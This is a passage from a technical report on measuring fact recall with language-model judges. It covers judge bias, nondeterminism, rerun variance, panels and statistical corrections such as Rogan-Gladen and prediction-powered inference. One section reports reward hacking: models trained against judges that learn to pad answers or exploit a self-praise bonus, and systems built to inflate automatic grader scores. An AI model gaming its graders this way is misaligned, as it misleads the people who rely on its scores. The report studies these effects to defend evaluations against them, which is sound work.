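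On IFEval, whose criteria are as simple as "no commas", the ratios ran from 0.98 to 1.47, and only two were clearly above 1. On a programming benchmark, where the judge had to decide whether code would pass a test, GPT-5's ratio was 20. When tasks were grouped by difficulty, it stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups. A likely reason is that a model makes the same mistake about a problem when judging code as when writing it. Coverage checks involve finding stated facts in a text, which doesn't require solving a problem, so IFEval is probably the better guide to them.

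The remaining bias for fact recall is therefore probably small. Suppose a judge falsely credits 10% of the facts missing from other models' responses and 13% of those missing from its own, a ratio of 1.3. A system from the judge's own family that covers 40% of the facts misses 60%, so it would gain an extra 0.6 × 3, or 1.8 percentage points. That could reverse the ranking of two nearly equal systems, but not of two that are 6 points apart. The calculation leaves out the facts that are present, which a judge may recognise more easily when they are written in its own style.

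Subjective criteria leave more room for bias. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points out of 100 higher than a panel of judges did, after adjustment for its general leniency. Judges showed more self-preference on criteria about communication than on criteria about accuracy. Llama 4 Maverick, however, was harder on its own responses than on other models'. In the IFEval test, a majority vote among judges from five model families reduced self-preference but didn't remove it.

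None of these tests covers the extraction of key facts. If a model from the same family as the system being scored lists those facts, the list may favour details that family tends to mention. Even a fair coverage check would then give that family's systems higher scores.

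## Repeating the measurement: reruns, prompts and changes of judge

A fact-recall score can change even when the response and the reference stay the same. The judge model may give a different verdict when rerun. An evaluator may reword the prompt or switch to another judge, and a company that hosts a model may update it under the same name. Differences between reruns are mostly random and average out over many questions, but a new prompt, judge or model version can shift all the scores in the same direction.

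### Why temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical output

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible token a score, and a setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the model always picks the token with the highest score, so it should produce the same output every time given the same prompt, but in practice the output often varies.

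Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a 2025 test in which a large Qwen model answered the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. They first differed on his birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight gave as "New York City".

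The differences start with rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can affect the result. For example, a computer calculates 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1, but (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, because the 0.1 is lost when added to such a large number. A server usually processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. The same request can therefore produce slightly different token scores at busy and quiet times. When Thinking Machines made the order independent of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a test with a smaller model, this fix increased the processing time from 26 to 42 seconds.

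Such small differences can change the model's choice only when two tokens are almost tied. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) compared a small model's top token at 32,640 steps when it processed a text alone and in a batch of 32. The top token changed at 62 steps (0.19%), and at all 62 the two leading tokens had nearly equal scores. No token changed in a similar test with more precise 32-bit numbers, which take about twice the memory and computing time.

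A coverage check that answers with a single word has few tokens that could change between runs, and for a clear-cut fact one of the two options should be much more probable than the other. A judge that lists facts or reasons before its verdict writes much more, and one changed token can affect everything after it. Without their fix, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching changed at least one token in 53.8% of the answers to a set of maths problems. Many of those changes were probably harmless, but such changes can also affect accuracy. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested reasoning models at temperature 0 under 12 combinations of hardware and batch size, and one model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of up to 9%.

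Even if a few reruns give the same output, a later one may differ. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test in which one prompt gave the same output when run alone, in a batch of 32 and in two batches of 128, but a different output in a batch of eight.

### Running the same judge again

Many evaluators leave the temperature above 0, which adds deliberate randomness. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open models as judges at a temperature of 0.6, three times each with the same prompts. In one task, the judge decided whether a summary was consistent with a news article. In another, it chose the better of two chatbot conversations or called a tie. They measured agreement between runs with *Krippendorff's alpha*:

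alpha = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Researchers commonly ask for at least 0.8.

| Judge | Summaries | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

If a judge used both labels equally often on the summaries, an alpha of 0.79 would mean that two runs disagreed on about one summary in ten, and an alpha of 0.33 would mean that they disagreed on about one in three. On the conversations, even Qwen3 gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time.

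A coverage check on one fact should be more stable than choosing the better conversation, which is partly a matter of taste. The summary task is closer to fact checking, but its prompt included an instruction to count missing key points as inconsistencies. Every summary leaves things out, so some of the variation may come from that instruction.

Haldar and Hockenmaier also conclude that turning sampling off makes the judge less accurate. The evidence for this is weak, because accuracy on the summaries fell by only 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points, which is about the size of the variation between runs or smaller. Taking the majority verdict of three runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points.

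Judges are more repeatable at temperature 0. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judge models, all on pairs of answers, and reran 16 of the judges three to five times. The average test-retest score, where 1 means identical verdicts, was 0.943 on MT-Bench, a benchmark of human preferences, and 0.911 on JudgeBench, a harder benchmark with objectively correct answers. They turned reasoning off where models had it, so judges that reason first may be less repeatable. They also turned off caching. Anyone who repeats the test with caching on may get saved verdicts instead of new ones, which would make any judge look perfectly consistent.

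### Rerunning extraction as well

When the judge also lists the key facts, a rerun can produce a different list, which changes the denominator of the score and often the numerator too. The numerator also changes if the judge gives a different verdict in the coverage check.

Suppose an evaluator scores the Curie response several times, and each time extraction returns one of three lists of facts. The first has the usual four facts. The second merges the two Nobel Prizes into one fact. The third splits the physics prize into three facts: that Curie won a prize in 1903, that it was in physics and that it was shared. Suppose also that the judge's verdict on whether "Polish-born" covers "born in Warsaw" varies between runs, while its other verdicts stay the same.

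| List from extraction | "Polish-born" rejected | "Polish-born" accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Four facts | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Prizes merged (three facts) | 0/3 | 1/3 |
| Physics prize split (six facts) | 2/6 | 3/6 |

With the four-fact list saved, the score is 0.25 or 0.5. If the judge always rejects "Polish-born" and only the list varies, the score ranges from 0 to 0.33. When the list and the judge's verdict both vary, it ranges from 0 to 0.5. If all six results are equally likely, the standard deviation is 0.17, compared with 0.125 for the saved list.

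The two kinds of variation can also offset each other. If extraction merged Curie's birthplace and birth year into one fact, the score would be 1/3 however the judge scored "Polish-born", because the response lacks the year. RAGAS answer correctness has another source of variation because the judge also splits the response into statements.

If 200 questions were all as unstable as the Curie example, their average score would have a standard deviation of only about 0.01 between runs. But a developer who uses individual scores to find which answers got worse could easily be misled.

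No published study appears to have rerun RAGAS answer correctness on the same responses. The closest is *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, which tested a metric called "Factual Correctness". RAGAS has a metric of the same name, but the implementation may differ. GPT-4o mini scored 200 instances per task ten times. The 95% interval for the average Factual Correctness score was 0.009 wide, the narrowest of the metrics tested; the widest was 0.021. Intervals of this size are small enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but they are comparable to typical gaps between adjacent models in the ranking. *MÖVE* therefore recommends reading its rankings as broad tiers.

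### Rewording the prompt

The wording of a prompt can change what counts as a match. For example, the Curie response only implies the year of the chemistry prize. A judge told to look for facts the response "states" might reject that fact, while one told to include facts a reader can infer should accept it. The strict score would be 0/4 with the first wording and 1/4 with the second. Rerunning either prompt would not reveal this difference.

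Changing the prompt could have a large effect on older judges, as GPT-3.5's results on EVOUNA showed. Newer judges are probably less sensitive. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports a limited check with several prompts, in which stronger judges were more stable and the order of the model families stayed the same. The check covered only pairwise choices, and judges' scores could change even if the order of the judges doesn't.

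An evaluator can measure the effect of prompt wording by scoring the same responses with two or three reasonable versions of the judge prompt. If two systems swap ranks between versions, their order depends on the choice of prompt.

### Switching to another judge

Yang and colleagues tested two common upgrades on four sets of human-labelled answers: switching to a larger model (from Qwen3 1.7B up to 32B) and switching to a newer release (from MiniMax M2 up to M2.7).

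Only the step from 1.7B to 4B clearly improved results, and it did so on two of the four datasets. On LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately tricky pairs, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 61.7%. Later steps made less difference and sometimes made results worse, and no step between MiniMax releases made a statistically significant difference. No judge was best on all four datasets.

Similar accuracy doesn't make two judges interchangeable, because one may be more lenient than the other. In *Large-Scale Study of Human Memory for Meaningful Narratives* (Georgiou, Can and colleagues, 2024), people read a story and retold it, and an OpenAI model marked which of the story's clauses each retelling contained. This measures fact recall in people instead of in a system under test. With the same prompt, GPT-3.5 scored more generously than GPT-4 and put nearly every clause's recall rate above the human scorers'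 average. Georgiou and colleagues think a better prompt might have reduced the bias.

A judge's ranking on one general benchmark is a poor guide to how well it will do on other tasks. Norman and colleagues ranked their 21 judges on three benchmarks by kappa, which measures agreement with the labels, corrected for chance. Their abstract gives the largest shift between benchmarks as 14 places, but in their results Llama 3.3 70B falls 15 places, from 5th on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench. These shifts are partly due to the judges' similar scores on MT-Bench, where kappa ranges only from 0.38 to 0.51, compared with 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench. JudgeBench is the more relevant of the two for choosing a fact-recall judge because its labels are about correctness, but a sample of the evaluator's own facts would be better than either.

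Raw agreement makes judges look more reliable than kappa does, because kappa corrects for agreement by chance. On MT-Bench, raw agreement was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa for every judge, so a judge that agreed with people about 85% of the time had a kappa of only about 0.5. The gap depends on the labels. GPT-4o agreed with the assessors 85% of the time on the edited facts at TREC 2024, and the same correction gives a kappa of about 0.65.

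When a team changes judges, it can rescore its saved responses with the new judge. Otherwise, a rise in the score could be due to a change in the product or to the change of judge.

### Updates without notice

A hosted model can change while keeping the same name. Georgiou and colleagues documented an early case in 2023. Three of them scored 30 retellings of a story by hand, and the team compared their average scores with GPT-4's. Across the story's clauses, the correlation was 0.89 when they called "gpt-4" on 23 May and 0.94 when they called it on 3 July.

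The May and July scores, produced under the same model name about six weeks apart, correlated at 0.92. Ordinary rerun variation is unlikely to explain the difference, because the July scores correlated at 0.99 with those from a fixed version that OpenAI had released in June. The difference was roughly as large as that between two of the three human scorers, whose scores correlated with each other at 0.86 to 0.96.

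This update brought the judge closer to the human scorers, but a series of scores from before and after it would still have mixed two measurements. Correlations also don't show whether the average score rose or fell, which is what a team tracking its product would notice.

Georgiou and colleagues used the fixed version for the rest of their study. A fixed version works until the provider withdraws it, as OpenAI eventually does with old versions. Evaluators can avoid this by storing an open model and running it locally, though batching and hardware can still cause small differences. Norman and colleagues note that hosted models sometimes change without notice, and describe their results as a snapshot from March and April 2026.

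A team can detect changes in the judge by keeping a set of responses with known scores and rescoring it at regular intervals. If the average score changes by more than it does in same-day reruns, the judge has probably changed.

### Panels and shared errors

A majority vote can be more reliable than a single judgement, but the gain depends on the judges' errors being independent. If each judge is right 80% of the time and errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time with three judges and 94.2% with five.

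Yang and colleagues sampled the same judge several times and measured how strongly its errors were correlated between votes. On LLMBar the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models. They then predicted the majority's accuracy with a formula that takes the correlation into account, and the typical error of its predictions was under one percentage point. For a judge that is right 80% of the time, with a correlation of 0.7, the same formula gives:

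| Votes | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 80.5% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 80.7% |

The measured gains were small too. Going from one vote to five raised Qwen3 1.7B's accuracy on LLMBar by 1.9 points, from 46.3% to 48.2%. Haldar and Hockenmaier gained a similar 1.2 to 2.5 points from three votes.

Panels of different models also did worse than they would have if the models' errors were independent. Models trained on much of the same text may share misconceptions, and every model on the panel sees the same prompt. In a fact-recall test they also share the reference and the list of facts, so a badly worded fact could mislead the whole panel.

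In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) tested panels of five to 17 judges on five benchmarks and found that the majority verdict was wrong in 19% to 37% of cases. Some verdicts were wrong even when at least 80% of the judges agreed. In one example from Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, the panel unanimously chose the answer with the lower human ranking.

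To address this, they estimate which individual verdicts are risky without using human labels. They fit a statistical model that predicts each judge's verdict from the other judges' verdicts. A verdict gets a higher risk score if the predicted preference is close to 50:50, if individual judges are unsure or depart from the prediction, or if the verdicts depend on details such as the order of the answers. The unanimous error above had an extreme score for dependence on such details.

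On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, the panel was wrong in 23.0% of all cases but in 6.2% of the half with the lowest risk scores. With a simpler risk score, based on how close the panel's average probability was to 50:50, the error rate in the lowest-risk half was 7.9%, so most of the benefit doesn't require the full method. A fact-recall evaluator could similarly have a person check the facts on which the verdict changes between judges or prompts. This would not catch an error that every judge makes under every prompt.

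Panels of judges make verdicts more consistent. Feng and colleagues compared judges' choices when the answers were shown in both orders, and found that panels improved consistency by up to 15%. But if the judges on a panel share a misconception, their verdicts will be consistently wrong.

### Repeatable but wrong

Norman and colleagues found two judges whose verdicts hardly changed between runs but depended heavily on the order of the answers. Each pair appeared in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose each position half the time. Qwen 3 8B, which had the highest test-retest score in the study (0.992), chose one position about 69% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a test-retest score of 0.988 and chose one position about 63% of the time. Other judges were repeatable without such a strong bias, so a high test-retest score doesn't indicate whether a judge is strongly biased by position.

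The same study found almost no length bias. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. However, Norman and colleagues used only one prompt and warn against assuming that the result holds for other prompts.

Averages can be repeatable even when many of the verdicts behind them are inconsistent. Feng and colleagues ran a small Qwen3 model ten times on 650 questions and measured how often it failed to reverse its verdict when the two answers were swapped. The average had a standard deviation of only about 0.0015 across runs, but the model's verdicts were inconsistent for 44.4% of a separate sample of 1,120 pairs.

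A coverage check doesn't involve ordering a pair of answers, but it can be just as consistently wrong. If a judge accepts "Polish-born" for "born in Warsaw" on every run, the Curie response always scores 2/4, although strict recall is 1/4. If the score varied between 1/4 and 2/4, the variation would at least show that one verdict was doubtful. Repeatability is necessary because a score that changes between runs can't be right every time, but finding a stable error requires comparing the judge's verdicts with human labels for the same facts.

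## Systems built to score well on the metric

A fact-recall score can agree well with human judgement on ordinary systems and still fail once developers use it as a target. If they keep whichever version scores highest, or train a model on the score, they favour anything that raises it, including responses the judge wrongly credits. This can happen without any intention to cheat, and is an example of *Goodhart's law*, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

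### Padding and its countermeasures

Recall alone doesn't penalise padding, so the easiest way to raise a recall score is to list every plausible fact. Unlike accidental length bias, this works even when the judge makes no errors, because the answer does contain the key facts.

*LongRLVR* (2026), which trains models to select useful passages from long texts, rejects plain recall as a reward because a model could maximise it by selecting every passage. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) reports similar behaviour in a model trained to name emotions. The word-matching score did not count synonyms as matches, so each extra word gave the model another chance of a match without any penalty, and it produced long lists. The researchers added length penalties to the reward.

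Suppose a question has four key facts. A focused answer makes five statements, three of which match key facts, while a padded answer makes 40 statements and includes all four.

| Score | Focused answer | Padded answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Precision | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| F with β = 3 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| F with β = 5 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

When precision is counted as well, the focused answer scores higher under F1, but the two answers tie with a β of 5, the value TREC used in 2003. As in RAGAS, counting precision also lowers the scores of honest answers that include true statements missing from the reference. Three such statements would lower the focused answer's F1 from 0.67 to 0.50.

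*Fact density* is the number of key facts covered divided by the number of sentences. With one statement per sentence, the focused answer has a density of 0.6 and the padded one 0.1. But packing eight statements into each sentence would raise the padded answer's density to 0.8. Adding a sentence of explanation after each fact halves an honest answer's density.

Length limits are the simplest countermeasure. TREC's RAG track allows 400 words, and AutoNuggetizer's lists have up to 20 facts, which leaves 20 words per fact. An answer that uses 40 words to explain or qualify each fact can cover only half of a full list. A system that writes 12-word facts has room for 33, so it could cover all 20 and still make 13 wrong guesses. Lawrie and colleagues give a tighter limit for RAGTIME's short reports of 2,000 characters, or about 125 for each fact on an average list. A limit makes sense when users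 want a short answer, but it doesn't remove the incentive to replace explanation with more facts.

### What inside information is worth

A system can pad its answers without knowing anything about the grader. Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much a system can gain from such knowledge in *Insider Knowledge*. They built a report-writing system called Crucible and scored it with Auto-ARGUE, the automatic grader used in RAGTIME. They used Llama 3.3 70B both to write the reports and to judge them.

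The test used 19 report requests from TREC's 2024 NeuCLIR track, with source documents in Chinese, Russian and Persian. For each request, assessors had written 10 to 20 key facts as questions with answers, without help from a language model. Crucible works similarly to the grader. It generates its own list of questions and answers, extracts matching sentences from the retrieved documents, and assembles them into a report with citations.

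| Information used | Change in the automatic scores |
|---|---|
| The type of metric | 16% to 100% higher than GINGER, a similar system designed for a different evaluation |
| The judge's prompts | Citation support up 18% to 33%, fact density up 11% to 140%, recall mostly lower |
| The assessors' key facts | Recall up 44% to 59% |
| The key facts and the prompts | 0.97 to 0.99 on recall, density, relevant sentences and citation support |

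The comparison between Crucible and GINGER is weak evidence, because the systems differ in more than their knowledge of the metric. The other tests changed Crucible itself. To exploit the prompts, Crucible ran the judge's checks on its draft and deleted the sentences that failed. Recall mostly fell because this filter can only remove text.

The near-perfect scores come from a worst case in which Crucible had the exact list of questions. The recall score may be accurate, since a report written to answer those questions probably contains the facts. But it doesn't show how well Crucible would do on a request whose list it didn't have.

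A system's questions can partly overlap with the assessors' questions without a leak. For a request about lawsuits over the weedkiller Roundup, Crucible generated a question about how much a court had ordered the manufacturer, Bayer, to pay Dewayne Johnson, and the same question was on the assessors' list.

There is little human evidence on whether the higher scores reflected better reports. The researchers compared two Roundup reports, one from the basic system and one written with the leaked facts and prompts, and disagreed about which contained more relevant facts. The basic report had a wide range of figures on court cases and settlements, while the other named the parties more clearly and, according to one researcher, had more faithful citations. The researchers had developed the system themselves and compared reports for only one request, so their judgments don't settle the question.

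The team also entered versions of Crucible in TREC 2025, without access to the assessors' facts. In RAGTIME, improving Crucible's own list raised recall from 0.27 to 0.33. Filtering citations with the judge's prompt raised automatic citation support from 0.83 to 0.99, and the various methods all scored between 0.97 and 0.99. In the RAG track, where people checked the citations, the team's methods scored between 0.59 and 0.80. The two tracks had different requests, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the methods differed much more in the human checks than in the automatic ones.

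### Circularity

*Circularity* arises when a system and its grader share a component, such as a model, a prompt or a method of extracting facts. It can improve the system while invalidating its score. Suppose half of a system's draft sentences cover the intended fact, and the judge credits 90% of those and 10% of the rest. If the system deletes every sentence the judge rejects, the share that covers the intended fact rises from 50% to 90%. But the same judge, giving the same verdicts again, would credit 100% of the remaining sentences. A different judge with the same error rates and independent errors would credit 82%.

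The best evidence comes from document ranking. Clarke and Dietz describe a run that a University of Waterloo team designed to exploit UMBRELA, TREC's automatic relevance judge. It ranked 5th under automatic assessment and 28th under human assessment. Another Waterloo run used a model judge to reorder a baseline system's results, and it improved under both assessments, from 9th to 4th place with human assessors and from 7th to 3rd with UMBRELA.

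They then simulated what would happen if every system reordered its results with UMBRELA. Among the top 60 systems, tau between the human and automatic rankings fell from 0.84 to 0.63. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 with UMBRELA's labels but only 0.68 to 0.72 with human labels. The simulation is a worst case because it used the same labels for reordering and scoring. Tau may also have fallen partly because reordering made the systems more alike, which makes any ranking less stable. People had judged only 27 of the questions.

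For fact recall, the closest parallel is a system that extracts facts the same way the grader does. Dietz, Li and colleagues expect the system's facts to overlap more with the grader's list when a language model drafts that list, even if people edit it. Partly for this reason, Dietz advises having people choose the facts.

It may matter less when the writer and judge share only the model. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) had three models judge identical answers, some of which repeated a planted false claim. Among answers that didn't repeat the claim, the judge that was the same model as the writer flagged 4.3 percentage points fewer than the other two judges. The study doesn't interpret this as leniency, because the judges looked for any unsupported content, while the labels covered only the planted claim.

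The TREC organisers do not appear to have published a direct reply to the charge of circularity. They originally argued, in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024), that UMBRELA could replace manual assessment for ranking runs and that adding human work to the automatic process brought no obvious benefit. For fact recall, Pradeep and colleagues propose using human annotations to validate and calibrate the automatic method.

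The organisers had people assess document relevance in the 2025 RAG track, as Upadhyay and colleagues describe, but a model did all the coverage checking in 2026. One organiser, Nick Craswell, co-wrote *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* with Clarke and Dietz (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025), which warns of circularity. The paper accepts that UMBRELA was valid for systems that didn't include a model judge, as most in 2024 did not. The organisers' result could therefore be right about those systems and still be a poor guide to later ones.

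### Fact recall as a training reward

Reinforcement learning optimizes for a metric more strongly than a developer choosing between versions does. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a judge scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Over many repetitions, the model can learn to write responses that the judge wrongly scores highly, even if nobody is looking for the judge's errors.

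*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case in which some judges credited responses with no content, and a model in one training run ended up producing little else. The problem varied widely between judges, and retraining a judge on examples of such responses almost eliminated it.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on medical and science questions, each with a list of weighted criteria. In a sample of 500 prompts, criteria for stating facts carried 71% of the weight, those for disclaimers and style another 20%, and those for avoiding errors or unwanted content under 9%.

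They trained the model with either GPT-4o mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, and checked the results with a panel of three newer models. With GPT-4o mini on medical questions, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the newly credited criteria early in training and 65% later. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common error was crediting a response that met only one part of a multi-part criterion, which is a good reason to split key facts into single claims before using them as a reward.

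Better judging solved only part of the problem. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The panel then rated responses from before and after training, without seeing the criteria.

| Quality, from 1 to 7 | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
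| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

On 70% of the prompts where both methods gave a clear winner, judges with the criteria preferred the trained model and judges without them preferred the untrained one. The judges without criteria were prompted to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer, which may have contributed to this disagreement. The loss in overall quality was also much smaller on HealthBench, at 0.24 points.

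Responses that met more of the criteria for including content tended to have more false claims, but not a higher share of false claims. This fits the padding explanation, since each extra claim is another chance to be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues note that these correlations don't prove that the criteria caused the decline.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence of cause by adding a known bias to the reward, such as a bonus for self-praise. In six of eight settings, the model learned to exploit the bias while its score without the added bias stalled or fell. The model scored 47.4 on HealthBench when trained without the bias and 36.1 when trained with a judge that rewarded self-praise. Exploitation began between steps 68 and 478, so a short trial run could miss it.

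### Defences that researchers have tested

Hiding the fact list removes the largest advantage in the Crucible experiments, but only if models can't guess the facts. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues suggest having a model predict the list and checking how much the system rankings change when the predicted list replaces the real one. Keeping the list secret also makes it harder for others to check the scores. Dietz, Li and colleagues recommend platforms that run evaluations without revealing the test material. A simpler compromise is to publish the list after each comparison and write a new one for the next.

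Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tested hiding some of the scoring criteria during training. At each step they left out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria, so the model couldn't rely on any one of them being rewarded. On science questions, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 57.4% late in training with half the criteria hidden, compared with 50.4% with none hidden. Its score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without hiding.

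The same study shows the value of using a different judge for final scoring. On medical questions with all the criteria in use, the score from the training judge rose to 72%, while the score from a stronger judge peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined. Without the second judge, the later training would have looked like progress. The second judge cost about 20 times as much, so the researchers used it only every 20 steps.

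The final judge's independence may matter as much as its accuracy. Mahmoud and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B was about as accurate as the individual panel members when compared against science experts' labels, yet the panel still rejected some of the criteria that GPT-OSS-120B had newly credited. But a different judge using the same list of criteria can't correct for anything missing from that list.

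Human checks revealed the problem in the Waterloo run and distinguished between Crucible's citation methods. A small sample can be enough when the inflation is large. In the medical run that Yang, Guo and colleagues describe, the stronger judge rejected more than half of the criteria that the training judge credited late in training. If people agreed with the stronger judge, checking 20 credited criteria would find about 12 errors. The sample should come mainly from credited facts, because the training judge rarely missed facts that the stronger judge accepted. Reviewers also need to read some whole responses without the list, since checking listed facts won't reveal padding or false claims elsewhere.

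## Correcting and reporting scores from an imperfect judge

When people check a sample of a judge's verdicts, they learn how often it misses a fact and how often it credits one that isn't there. An evaluator can use those two rates to correct the score on the unchecked answers.

### The error model

The judge credits a fact either correctly, because the response contains it, or by mistake. Across many facts, this gives:

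observed recall = true recall × sensitivity + (1 − true recall) × false-credit rate

If responses contain 60% of the key facts, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a false-credit rate of 0.10, the observed recall is (0.60 × 0.85) + (0.40 × 0.10) = 0.55.

Missed facts lower the score and false credit raises it. The two errors cancel out at one level of true recall:

false-credit rate ÷ (1 − sensitivity + false-credit rate)

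The judge's score is too high when the true score is below this level, and too low when it is above. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-credit rate of 0.3, whose errors cancel out at a true score of 0.75. For GPT-4o on the edited facts at TREC 2024, the level was about 0.14, so GPT-4o would score almost any reasonable system too low.

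Judge errors also shrink the observed differences between systems. If the judge has the same error rates on two systems, the observed gap is the true gap multiplied by *Youden's J*, which is the judge's sensitivity minus its false-credit rate. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that credits absent facts as often as present ones. GPT-4o's J at TREC was about 0.62, which turns a true gap of 10 points into an observed gap of about 6.

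### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Solving the error model for true recall gives:

true recall = (observed recall − false-credit rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-credit rate)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues apply it to language models used as judges.

The TREC 2024 verdicts that Pradeep and colleagues published allow a small test. On the edited facts, GPT-4o had a sensitivity of 0.67 and a false-credit rate of 0.05.

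Putting its score on those same facts into the formula returns the assessors' score by construction, which proves nothing. The handwritten facts are a fairer test, because they belong to 20 other questions. GPT-4o credited 24.6% of them:

(0.246 − 0.053) ÷ (0.669 − 0.053) ≈ 0.31

The assessors' figure was 33.6%, so the correction reduces the error from 9 points to about 2. Most of the remaining error comes from the false-credit rate, which was slightly lower on the handwritten facts (0.04).

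This was an easy case because both sets had the same judge, prompt and systems. The 2025 scores came from a different and more lenient judge. Applying the 2024 rates to them would have raised the average vital score from 0.34 to about 0.47, further from the assessors' average of 0.25.

The formula depends on three assumptions. The judge must credit present facts more often than absent ones. Its error rates must be the same in the labelled sample as in the data being corrected, although true recall can differ. The human labels must also be correct. At TREC, the assessor who prepared a question's list also checked the answers against it, which kept the interpretation consistent but left nobody else to catch that assessor's mistakes.

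The correction also magnifies noise, because it divides by J. With a J of 0.62, a random error of one point in the observed score becomes 1.6 points in the corrected one.

### When error rates differ between systems

A correction that works on average can still get a comparison wrong. If two systems have the same true recall, but system B writes vaguer answers and the judge gives it more false credit, B can still score higher after the correction.

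| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True recall | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sensitivity | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| False-credit rate | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Observed recall | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Corrected with each system's own rates | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Corrected with the average rates | 0.47 | 0.53 |

Correcting both systems with the average rates widens the false gap from 5 points to almost 7. The TREC verdicts above pool the answers of 45 runs, so they can't show how much the rates varied between systems.

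Adding questions only makes the false result look more certain. If the scores on single questions have a standard deviation of 0.25, a gap of 5 points over 1,000 questions is about 4.5 standard errors, well past the usual threshold for statistical significance. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found in simulations that tests on raw judge scores produce too many false positives. For many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk of a false positive was highest when the judge agreed with people almost perfectly, probably because such a judge adds little random noise, so even a small bias towards one system can produce a significant difference.

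Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly a shared correction can fail on real data. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, and judge models marked the answers as correct or incorrect. On the biology questions, Gemma was really 4.8 points more accurate. These are the estimates with Mistral Large as the judge:

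| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |

The shared correction made a wrong result much worse, and using separate rates gave an interval too wide to use. The judge was very poor at this task, with a J of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Coverage checks are probably easier, based on the TREC figure of 0.62.

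Fiedler recommends estimating J for each system and treating a clear difference as a warning. But a shared correction can still mislead when there is no clear difference. On the maths questions, J was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, and the interval for the difference included zero. The models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

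### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) doesn't need the judge's error rates. People score a random sample of a system's answers, and the evaluator measures how far the judge's average is from theirs on that sample. Subtracting this error from the judge's average on the other answers gives the estimate:

PPI estimate = judge's average on unlabelled answers − (judge's average − human average, on labelled answers)

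Suppose a system answers 500 questions and people score 50 of the answers. The human average on those 50 is 0.46 and the judge's is 0.38, so the judge scores them 0.08 too low on average. If the judge's average on the other 450 is 0.40, adding 0.08 gives a corrected estimate of 0.48.

A tuned version, PPI++, adds a weight, λ, that controls how much the judge counts:

PPI++ estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on unlabelled answers − judge's average on labelled answers)

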